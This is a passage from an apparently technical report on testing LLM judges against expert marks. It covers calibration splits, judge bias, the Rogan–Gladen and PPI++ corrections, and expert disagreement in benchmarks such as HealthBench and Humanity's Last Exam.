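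Clustering also affects the best use of experts' time. The 82,500 marks in *ClinConsensus* come from 250 cases, and adding more criteria to those cases would provide little information about how much physicians would agree on new ones. If experts have time to mark 60 answers, marking one answer to each of 60 questions will usually give a more precise estimate of agreement than marking four answers to each of 15.

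## Choosing, tuning and testing the model judge

A benchmark owner can bring a judge's marks closer to the experts' by changing the judge's model, prompt or settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Agreement statistics help in choosing between versions, but they overstate the chosen version's agreement with the experts if they are calculated from the same marks used to choose it.

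### Separate marks for tuning and testing

The usual protection is to divide the expert-marked answers into a *calibration set*, on which the owner adjusts the judge, and a *held-out expert set*, which stays out of all adjustment:

1. Experts mark a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. The owner splits the sample by question, so that all answers to one question go into the same set.
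3. The owner tries different models, prompts, examples and settings on the calibration set, and repeats this until the results stop improving.
4. The best version marks the held-out set once.
5. The owner freezes the model, prompt and settings, and records their versions with every score.

If the owner adjusts the judge again after a disappointing result in step 4, the held-out set has become part of the calibration set, so the next test needs new expert marks.

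Agreement on the calibration set is too high partly because of luck. Suppose ten prompts would each agree with the experts on 80% of answers in the long run. On a sample of 100 answers, each prompt's measured agreement will typically be about 4 points off. If these errors were independent, the best of the ten prompts would score about 86% on average. The owner would pick that prompt and report 86%, but it would agree with the experts on only about 80% of new answers. Real prompts for the same model share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

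The other reason is that an owner who reads the disagreements and adds an instruction for each one will fix those particular marks, whether or not the instructions improve the judge's marking of other answers. The same applies to worked examples. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, includes samples of expert marking in its judge's prompt. The judge's agreement with experts on those same answers would be meaningless as a test.

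Step 1 matters because people tend to go along with a verdict they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, acknowledges this problem in its human labels, because the labeling form showed the judge's verdict.

A random sample may also contain too few serious errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 would typically contain two defective outputs, so missing one lowers the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the sample deliberately includes 40 defective outputs, each miss lowers the rate by only 2.5 points, but the owner must then reweight the results to match the actual defect rate.

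### A test planned before the marks exist

Gumus fixed the plan for testing the judge of *EvidenceAgentBench* before any physician had graded an answer. On 6 November 2026, Gumus drew a sample of 52 answers, from four models responding to the same 13 questions, and later published a digital fingerprint of the sample that would reveal any change.

Physicians and the judge will receive the same question, answer, list of sources the model retrieved and criteria. Two candidate judges will grade the same answers with the final rubric wording before anyone opens the physicians' files. The one with the higher macro F1 against the physicians will become the official judge. If the scores tie to three decimals, the current judge will remain.

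This plan prevents Gumus from choosing a favourable sample or statistic after seeing the results. However, Gumus will use the same 52 answers to choose the judge and to measure its agreement, which can inflate the measured agreement. With only two candidates, the inflation should be small, and Gumus will publish both judges' results.

The sample size is a bigger limitation. If only one physician grades, Gumus expects the confidence interval for kappa to extend 0.10 to 0.14 in each direction.

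### HealthBench and its judge test

Many later medical benchmarks are based on HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Each conversation ends with a user message that the evaluated model has to answer.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. One rubric, for example, gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals and answering under uncertainty.

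GPT-4.1 judges each criterion separately. A model's score is its average share of the available positive points, clipped to between 0 and 1.

To test the judge, OpenAI used 34 *consensus criteria*, which many conversations share. Physicians gave 60,896 grades on 29,511 examples of model answers, and the judge's macro F1 against them was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 of these examples and got 0.707, while the macro F1 between physicians was 0.681. The repeat compared the judge with each physician's individual grade rather than the majority grade, which would have been easier to match.

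This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 marks the shared criteria about as consistently as another physician would. But physicians agreed with each other only modestly, partly because their medical opinions differed.

The test leaves out the criteria written for individual conversations, which made up 85% of those that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied. Most of a HealthBench score therefore depends on a kind of criterion that the test did not cover. Shared criteria describe general behaviour, such as referring an emergency to urgent care, whereas a conversation-specific criterion may require a particular drug or dose. Such a criterion might be easier to judge because it is concrete, or harder because the judge has to recognise medically equivalent answers.

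Later benchmarks have tested judges on item-specific criteria. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared its judge with two physicians on 50 cases. *JHealthBench-L* tested nine combinations of model and settings against 997 marks covering the full rubrics of 77 cases. Physicians marked one answer to each case, and a group that included physicians settled disagreements. The judges scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on an F1 measure that balances the two verdicts.

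Surprisingly, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, came first with its extended reasoning switched off, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen's score to between 0.820 and 0.825. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge. The top four judges scored within 0.005 of each other, too close to identify a real winner.

All nine judges scored above the physicians' agreement with each other (0.756), but this comparison favours the judges because their target was the settled marks. The best judge's total score for a case was off by 0.144 on average, where full marks are 1. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same F1 as the best judge, but its average error was 0.187. Two judges can agree with experts equally often but have different errors in the total score, because some criteria carry more points and some errors cancel out.

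### Setting a minimum standard

Some benchmark owners state in advance how well a judge must do before they will use it. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) sets such a rule for a military planning benchmark. Each of its ten scenarios gives the model a packet of documents and asks for a brief analysing the mission. Experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no criteria for marking the briefs.

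Four qualified planners each marked the same 190 verdicts, from 19 criteria on each of ten briefs. They split two against two on 26, which left 164 with a majority. A model judge's kappa with the planners' majority had to be at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another, and its F1 on failed criteria had to be at least 0.80.

| Judge | Kappa with the majority | F1 on failed criteria |
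|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, strict prompt | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6, softer prompt | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strict prompt | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5, strict prompt | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5, strict prompt | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.43, so only GPT-5.6 with the strict prompt met both conditions.

The first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because it compares the judge with a majority but each expert with another individual. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, leaving out each planner in turn and comparing both that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. The average kappa was 0.46 for the judge and 0.52 for the planners. The judge was within the planners' range but would have failed a rule requiring it to match the average planner.

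The choice of prompt also raised the figure slightly. The strict prompt had the highest kappa both on the half of the criteria that the researchers had designated in advance (0.61) and on all the criteria (0.54). If the two halves had a similar mix of verdicts, the kappa on the other half must have been about 0.47, which would still meet the first condition, but by a much smaller margin.

Agreement was lowest on the criteria for harmful mistakes, with a kappa of 0.21 for the most serious ones. In their notes, the graders blamed confusing wording, because a "pass" on these criteria meant that the mistake was present. The researchers corrected 13 such criteria before marking the benchmark, but the planners did not mark the new versions.

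*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a weaker rule. It had three senior physicians mark 159 items and accepts a judge if its macro F1 is no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro F1 includes the physicians' average. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

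### What makes a judge more accurate

Testing a judge on one benchmark can't show whether it would do well on others. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases for comparing judges directly. Each case has a model's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. Of these cases, 1,615 use long research reports and 843 use records of a coding agent's work. The coding records average 49,400 tokens (word fragments).

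Two groups labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then rechecked the disagreements. They had already removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, so the test has fewer such criteria than ordinary marking.

Its main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones:

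| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Weakest judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The best judges are about as accurate as trained people on these tasks, even though the human figures have an advantage because the labellers' own marks helped determine the final labels. Recognising a correct answer may take more specialised knowledge in medicine or law, which these tasks don't cover.

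The judges made two main kinds of mistake. They either passed an output that met only part of a criterion (a false pass) or failed one for lacking something the criterion did not require (a false fail). GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records but permissive on research reports, so a judge's leniency in one field may not carry over to another. The three leading judges made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records.

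Peng and colleagues tested several common ways to improve a judge, using six models and a fifth of the data:

- **A stricter prompt** raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt tuned for one judge may therefore be a bad choice for another.
- **Marking several criteria in one request** saves money and had small, mixed effects on research reports. On coding records, every judge got worse with four or five criteria per request, often by more than 10 points.
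- **Taking a majority of repeated verdicts** helped, mostly within the first three to five votes. More votes can't fix a mistake that the judge makes every time.

The judge in *MA-Bench* marks an entire rubric of 74 to 170 criteria in one request. These results suggest that this could reduce its accuracy, but the benchmark's expert test used the same procedure, so its agreement figures already include any such loss.

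### Rerunning or replacing the judge

Freezing the judge doesn't make its marks fully repeatable. When *JHealthBench-L* marked the same answers twice on 183 unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Farrow and colleagues repeated their comparison of original and altered HealthBench answers on another day, also with GPT-4.1. The result (a win, a tie or a loss for the original answer) stayed the same for 86.9% of 1,921 pairs, and the overall conclusions did not change.

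In *Benchmark Factory*, a system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) found that up to one in six verdicts changed between identical runs. But reruns explained almost none of the variation in scores, while differences between tasks explained 65% to 73% and the choice of judge 11% to 24%. Random changes largely cancel out over many answers, so a judge can be unreliable on a single answer and still produce a stable average.

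Replacing the judge with another model is a bigger change. It can shift the *level*, meaning that all the evaluated models score higher or lower, or it can change the *ranking*:

| Study | Change of judge | Effect on the level | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahidi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 | About 11.5 points higher | None |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | GPT-5.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 to 8 points higher for ten models | Small, though the third-placed model moved to first |
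| Gumus | Gemma 4 to Laguna S 2.1 | 4 to 10 points lower | Three pairs of models that had been too close to rank could now be ranked |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Between three open models | Win rates up to 36 points apart | One comparison reversed |

If one judge scores every model higher than another judge would by the same amount, comparisons between models marked by the same judge are unaffected. The difference matters when scores are held to a pass mark or compared with last year's scores from a different judge. Shahidi and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating any pass mark when the judge changes. Marking some of the old answers with the new judge would show how much of an apparent improvement comes from the change of judge.

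Gumus's results show that a single criterion can change a ranking. Two judges agreed on 94% of the criterion marks when the models had access to the published review. But in the smaller set of answers that Gumus studied most closely, the first judge applied the 4-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source to 1% of the answers, the second to 43%, and a third to 5%. Without that penalty, the first two judges' marks both supported the main ranking results. The judges probably differ on whether an indirectly relevant source counts as irrelevant, so the criterion needs to specify this.

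In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained existing models further on medical data, and three model judges disagreed about whether this had improved one of them, EuroLLM-9B. Each judge compared the new version's answers with the original's. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means the judge favoured neither version overall. The new version's win rate was 34.2% under Qwen3.8, 50.5% under Gemma 4 and 70.7% under Muse-Glimmer.

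For Apertus-70B, a larger model, all three judges preferred the new version, which had a win rate of 89.7% under their majority vote. The choice of judge matters most when the models are close. Another of the new models had a win rate of 58.8% against Google's MedGemma with Gemma 4 as the judge, but its 52.8% with Qwen3.8 as the judge was not clearly different from an even split.

### Self-preference, length and order

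Some differences between judges are systematic biases, such as *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour answers from the same model or from its developer's other models. Self-preference can change a ranking because it helps only some of the evaluated models.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing pairs of judges. A judge that scores every model family higher than the second judge does is lenient, but a larger gap for its own family suggests self-preference. Across judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, this extra gap ranged from −0.029 to +0.005 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, so none of the judges clearly favoured its own family. GPT-4o did not favour OpenAI's model in the 2025 Polish exam study either, though three judgments are weak evidence.

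These results don't rule out self-preference on other tasks. In *MA-Bench*, the judge checks whether a specific point is present, which depends less on taste than deciding which answer is better. Using a judge from a model family that is not under test avoids the problem, but few strong models remain when a benchmark covers all the large developers.

*Length bias* is harder to measure because a longer answer may be better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut every brief at 3,000 words. Removing that limit raised the rank correlation between models' average length and score from 0.26 to 0.70, raised the average score by 0.098, and moved Claude Opus 5 from third place to first. Most of this effect probably came from the extra content, since the rubric rewards each additional point.

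Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found a similar effect on HealthBench, where their version of Apertus-70B scored 49.3% and the original 39.4%. The new version also wrote longer answers. OpenAI's length adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers. After the adjustment, the scores were 40.3% and 35.7%, so the gain fell from 9.9 points to 4.6. The new version of Gemma 3 went from 1.4 points ahead of MedGemma to 2.2 points behind.

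In direct comparisons between those two models, longer answers did slightly better under both judges tested, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. This could reflect the judges' bias toward length or better content in the longer answers. Experts could help separate the two by comparing a long answer with a shorter one that makes the same points.

Some judges that compare two answers show *order bias*, a tendency to prefer the first or the second regardless of content. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its preference changes, which doubles the number of judgments. Rubrics avoid this bias when the judge marks a single answer against one criterion at a time.

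Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, released the *Judge Reliability Harness* in February 2026 to make such checks routine. The free software generates and runs tests of a chosen model and rubric in situations where ambiguity or nuance might make the marks unreliable. The problems that motivated it include judges' sensitivity to the prompt and their bias towards long answers and their own output. Such tests can be much cheaper than expert marking and can reveal that a judge changes its verdict when it shouldn't, but only expert marks can establish whether the original verdict was right.

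### How judging errors change a score

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and 120 of its answers are right, so its true score is 60%. The judge passes 80% of right answers and fails 85% of wrong ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Total** | **108** | **92** | **200** |

The judge passed 108 of the 200 answers, or 54%. It made 36 mistakes, but the score is only 12 answers too low because the 12 false passes cancel half of the 24 false fails. If there had been 24 of each, the score would have been right despite 48 wrong marks. An accurate average therefore doesn't mean a developer can trust the mark on any single answer.

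In general, let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers and $p$ the share that the judge passes. The judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The passes consist of right answers that the judge accepts and wrong answers that it also accepts:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

In the example, this is $0.80 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.40 = 0.54$. Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives

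$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

For this judge, the reported score is $0.65\theta + 0.15$. A 10-point difference between two models therefore shrinks to 6.5 points. Scores above about 43% are reported too low, and scores below that are reported too high. The ranking stays the same, which helps explain why replacing a judge often changes models' scores without changing their order.

This holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. Suppose a second model also has a true score of 60%, but the judge passes 90% of its right answers because the judge is biased toward that model's style. Its reported score is then $0.90 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.40$, or 60%, which puts it 6 points ahead of an equally good model.

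### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the last equation for $\theta$ recovers the true score from the reported one:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.54 + 0.85 - 1}{0.85 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.39}{0.65} = 0.60$$

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges. The benchmark owner estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from expert-marked answers.

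*Does the Citation Matter?* estimated how often the pages cited in Google's AI answers support the statements that cite them. A classifier found support for 47.1% of the statements. On 100 statements that people had checked, it recognised 51 of the 67 supported ones and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones. Correcting for these error rates raised the estimate to 56.7%.

The correction also widened the 95% confidence interval from 46.1–48.2% to 45.3–68.6%. The original interval was narrow because there were many statements, but it did not account for the classifier's errors. The corrected interval includes the uncertainty from having only 100 human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this kind of interval and proposes a way to choose the expert-marked answers that makes the interval narrower.

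Suppose the owner in the 200-answer example had estimated the judge's two rates from 60 right and 40 wrong answers by other models. The interval around the corrected 60% would run from about 44% to 76%. If the experts had instead marked 100 randomly chosen answers from this model, the average of their marks would be accurate to within about 10 points, without any judge. The correction is therefore most useful when the same expert marks can be used for many models.

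### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unreliable when the judge is little better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes the judge does better than chance. If a judge passes 55% of right answers and fails 55% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.10, so a 1-point error in the reported score becomes a 10-point error in the corrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator makes the result unstable and can greatly widen the interval.

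Having few expert marks of one kind causes a similar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one set of films from only three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's conversations in which people confirmed 23. When the judge reports no defects, the formula can't give a result above zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

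Corrected values can also be too high. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of how accurately judges choose between two answers, 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. For 28 of them, the entire confidence interval was above 100%, so the formula did not fit the data and a larger sample would not have helped. The judges' ranking stayed largely the same.

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the expert-marked answers as for the answers being scored. If they differ, the corrected score can be wrong but plausible, which is more dangerous than an impossible value because the owner has no sign that something is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated both rates from 164 labelled pairs and had to assume that they held for 65,704. On an expert benchmark, the rates could easily differ between models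 or between easy and hard questions.

The reported score of 60% is correct for the second model in the example, whose style the judge prefers. Adjusting it with the usual rates would wrongly raise it to (0.60 − 0.15)/0.65, or 69%, and the gap between two equally good models would grow from 6 points to 9.

The formula also treats the expert marks as correct, so the experts' errors carry over into the result. It works on yes-or-no marks, but a rubric score combines criteria with different points and error rates. Correcting a rubric score would require separate error rates for different kinds of criteria, and many more expert marks.

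An alternative is to have experts mark some answers from each evaluated model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes such a method, called PPI++:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the experts' average on the answers they marked, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's average on those answers, and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ is its average on the rest. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how much the judge's marks reduce the uncertainty.

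Suppose experts mark 50 of a model's answers and pass 62%, while the judge passes 56% of the same answers and 54% of the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 62 + (54 − 56), or 60%. The method doesn't need the judge to make errors at the same rate for every model, because it measures them on each model's own answers. Experts therefore have to mark answers from every new model.

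## Telling an error from reasonable expert disagreement

The corrections in the previous section assume the experts' marks are correct, but experts often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and only 48% on borderline cases.

When experts disagree on an item, one of them may have made a mistake, or the question may omit a fact that the answer depends on. A *contested item* is one on which competent experts, given the same information, still defend different answers. If a benchmark owner mistakes an error for a difference of opinion, a wrong answer key stays in place. If the owner makes the opposite mistake, models lose points for an answer that many experts would give.

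### A test in five steps

*Adjudication* is the procedure by which experts settle a disputed mark, key or criterion. The steps below combine safeguards that existing studies and examination rules mostly use separately:

1. At least three experts mark the answer independently. They don't see one another's marks, the judge's verdict or the name of the model.
2. Each expert writes down the fact, source or argument behind the mark, and any other mark they would also accept.
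3. Each expert lists what they had to assume. If the assumptions differ, the owner supplies the missing fact and the experts mark again.
4. The experts read one another's reasons, without names. They may change their marks, but must say which argument persuaded them.
5. The owner, or a senior expert who did not mark the answer, rules that the case is an error, a repairable ambiguity or a contested item.

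As in tests of an LLM judge, the experts mark without seeing earlier marks, so that those marks don't influence them. Nagl reports that German constitutional law does not forbid a second examiner from seeing the first one's grade, but matching grades are then weak evidence that the examiners agree. For the same reason, agreement statistics should use the marks the experts gave before they exchanged reasons.

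Suppose an invented question asks whether a 78-year-old should start taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and the key says yes. Any of the three rulings could apply:

| Ruling | Evidence that supports it | In the statin example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A source, fact or calculation contradicts one position, and nobody can answer the objection | The key relies on a guideline that covers only patients up to 75 |
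| Repairable ambiguity | Experts assumed different facts or read a word differently, and they agree once the owner fixes it | Some assumed an earlier heart attack, and all agree once the question says whether there was one |
| Contested item | Experts have the same facts and the same reading, and still defend different answers after exchanging reasons | All know that the patient has no heart disease, but they weigh thin trial evidence differently |

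A majority vote can't establish an error by itself, because four experts may share an outdated belief that a fifth has the source to disprove. Reviewers' failure to agree doesn't prove that an item is contested either, because they may lack the right specialist knowledge, as with some of HLE-Verified's uncertain items. An owner who can't support any of the three rulings should leave the case open and look for another expert.

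### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was meant to exclude contested questions. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) required every question to have an unambiguous answer that experts in the field accept. People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions in two rounds, but they did not have to check a question's full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes.

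The benchmark also accepted only questions that leading models failed, and such a filter lets wrong answer keys through. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. If each attempt had been a separate question, 5% had a wrong key, and the models never matched a wrong key, then 3,500 questions with wrong keys would have passed, or 27% of the 13,000. The true share is unknown, because contributors could revise a question and try again, and human reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000.

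In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how an agent called Crow and independent experts compared the official answers to 321 text-only questions with published research. They found that the literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points) and supported about 50%. For the other 20% or so, the verdict depended on interpretation.

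Three of the questions that FutureHouse criticised show how different the objections were:

- One question asks how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The key says one hour and cites a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampules, which people should use immediately. The text of the standard can settle this, so the key is an error if their reading is right.
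- Another key says that researchers have recorded adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find good sources for this. A failed search is weaker evidence than a contradiction, and the question's author mentioned several papers, so the next step would be to ask for them.
- A third question asks for the rarest noble gas in 2002 as a share of "all terrestrial matter", and the key says oganesson. Scientists have only ever made five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid. FutureHouse also objected that the literature does not count it as terrestrial matter. Much of this dispute is about definitions, and a more precise question could avoid it.

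The benchmark's team responded with its own review, reporting in a revised preprint that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule the team regarded as close to FutureHouse's method.

A simple calculation shows why the rule makes such a difference. Suppose 15% of questions are faulty, and each reviewer independently flags 80% of the faulty questions and 10% of the sound ones:

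| Rule for counting a question as faulty | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| The only reviewer flags it | 20.5% |
| At least one of three reviewers flags it | 38% |
| At least two of three flag it | 16% |
| All three flag it | 8% |

The questions and the reviewers' skill are the same in every row. With three reviewers, counting every question that at least one of them flags catches 99% of the faulty questions, but about 60% of the flagged questions are sound. Requiring all three to agree produces very few false alarms but misses nearly half of the faulty questions. A flag from one reviewer is therefore a good reason to examine a question, but counting every flagged question as an error overstates the error rate.

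The choice of rule could explain 7 of the 11 percentage points between 18% and 29%. The rest could come from the different sets of questions, the different reviewers, or FutureHouse's use of published evidence instead of expert opinion. FutureHouse's rate would also change under a different rule, rising to about 50% if answers that depended on interpretation counted as faulty.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) compares its 18% with the disagreement among physicians on complex health topics. This is a fair defense of the answer keys, but HLE's questions were also supposed to have unambiguous answers. A question on which experts reasonably disagree breaks that rule even if the official answer is defensible. Both audits found that a substantial share of these questions did not meet this standard.

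### Why physicians disagreed on HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in the 60,896 physician marks that OpenAI had used to test HealthBench's judge. The 186 physicians who gave the marks disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, each of which paired one answer with one criterion.

The researchers first asked what explains whether a physician marks a criterion as met. Their model divides each mark, coded as 1 for met and 0 for not met, into four parts:

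$$\text{mark} = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a$ is the physician's leniency, $b$ is how easy the criterion is to meet, and $e$ is everything else. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in marks, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

The 2.4% means that differences in physicians' general strictness were a minor problem. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points.

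The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers, because the model has no term for answer quality. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in the physicians' judgement of particular cases. Their other figures allow a rough separation. Two physicians marking the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For marks of 0 and 1, half of that rate is the variance within a case, which gives 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Roughly 58 of the 81.8 percentage points therefore reflect disagreement about particular cases, and the other 23 or so reflect differences between the answers.

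In a separate analysis, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the model. Word counts and similar features predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. A benchmark owner therefore can't expect to find the disputed cases with a simple automatic scan.

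The most useful result came from 8,526 cases for which other physicians had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

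Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed about an answer, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. The physicians were marking answers rather than choosing treatments, so two doctors who would treat a patient differently could still agree that a good answer mentions both options. But if the patient's age is missing, one doctor may want the answer to include a question about it, while another may accept a reasonable assumption.

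This is a good reason to check for missing information before calling an item contested. But adding context might not remove most of the disagreement, because the labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in splits. The comparison was also observational, so conversations with missing context may differ in other ways, such as having criteria that are harder to apply.

The biggest limitation is that 94.1% of the cases had only two graders. When they disagreed, the split was always one against one, so it can't show whether most physicians would take the same side or whether one of the two made a mistake. Two graders also miss many disputes. If 80% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two physicians chosen at random will split only 32% of the time, but a group of five will split 67% of the time. The 22.5% figure therefore depends on the number of graders as well as on the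 cases.

No physician marked the same case twice, so we can't distinguish stable differences of opinion from a physician's own inconsistency. That inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same slide twice repeated their diagnosis of one borderline condition only 53% of the time. The results also cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria.

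### The right to a defensible answer

Nagl explains that German examination law gives candidates an *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude, on contested questions. An examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently, with weighty reasons, even if the examiner prefers another solution. The rule is strict because some exams determine who may enter a profession, and the constitution protects the freedom to choose one.

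Under the rule, examiners can't mark a defensible answer wrong, but they can give it fewer points if its arguments are weak. German courts fully review whether an examiner wrongly rejected a defensible answer, but they give examiners much more freedom in judging how persuasive or well organised it was.

Candidates can also object to a mark. If they give substantial reasons, the original examiners must reconsider the mark themselves and cannot just defend it in writing.

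Benchmark owners don't have to follow these rules, but the separation is useful for writing rubrics. One criterion can check whether the conclusion is one of the defensible ones, and others can reward the quality of the argument.

An LLM judge that marks against a single reference solution may reject a defensible alternative. Nagl reports that when an LLM judge marked German case solutions on ten general criteria, it disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that the writer had reached by reasoning that differed from the reference solution's.

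### When every judge sides with the majority

A benchmark owner can also lose a defensible mark when choosing a judge. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council mark 15 essay answers from a mock bar exam, written by five participants, one of them a language model. The examiners didn't know a model had taken part and didn't see one another's marks. Then 26 LLM judges marked the same answers, using the same question, official grading rules and model answer.

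The examiners agreed well on two of the three questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. On the third, which asked whether a company was bound by its director's actions, alpha was −0.34. Most of the disagreement came from three answers that reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that decides the question, an exception for outsiders who act in good faith.

The official rules give 0 or 1 point out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. They don't say where an answer belongs if it omits the decisive section. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, while B and C did not:

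| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Of the 26 judges, 16 gave these three answers an average mark within the majority's range of 6 to 8, and six more were within a point of it. Three others fell between the majority's reading and examiner A's. No judge reproduced A's reading, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close, with inconsistent marks of 1, 0.5 and 5.5.

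Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied three of the judges in more detail, and all three named the missing section in their explanations for every disputed answer. These judges identified the same omission as examiner A but gave it less weight.

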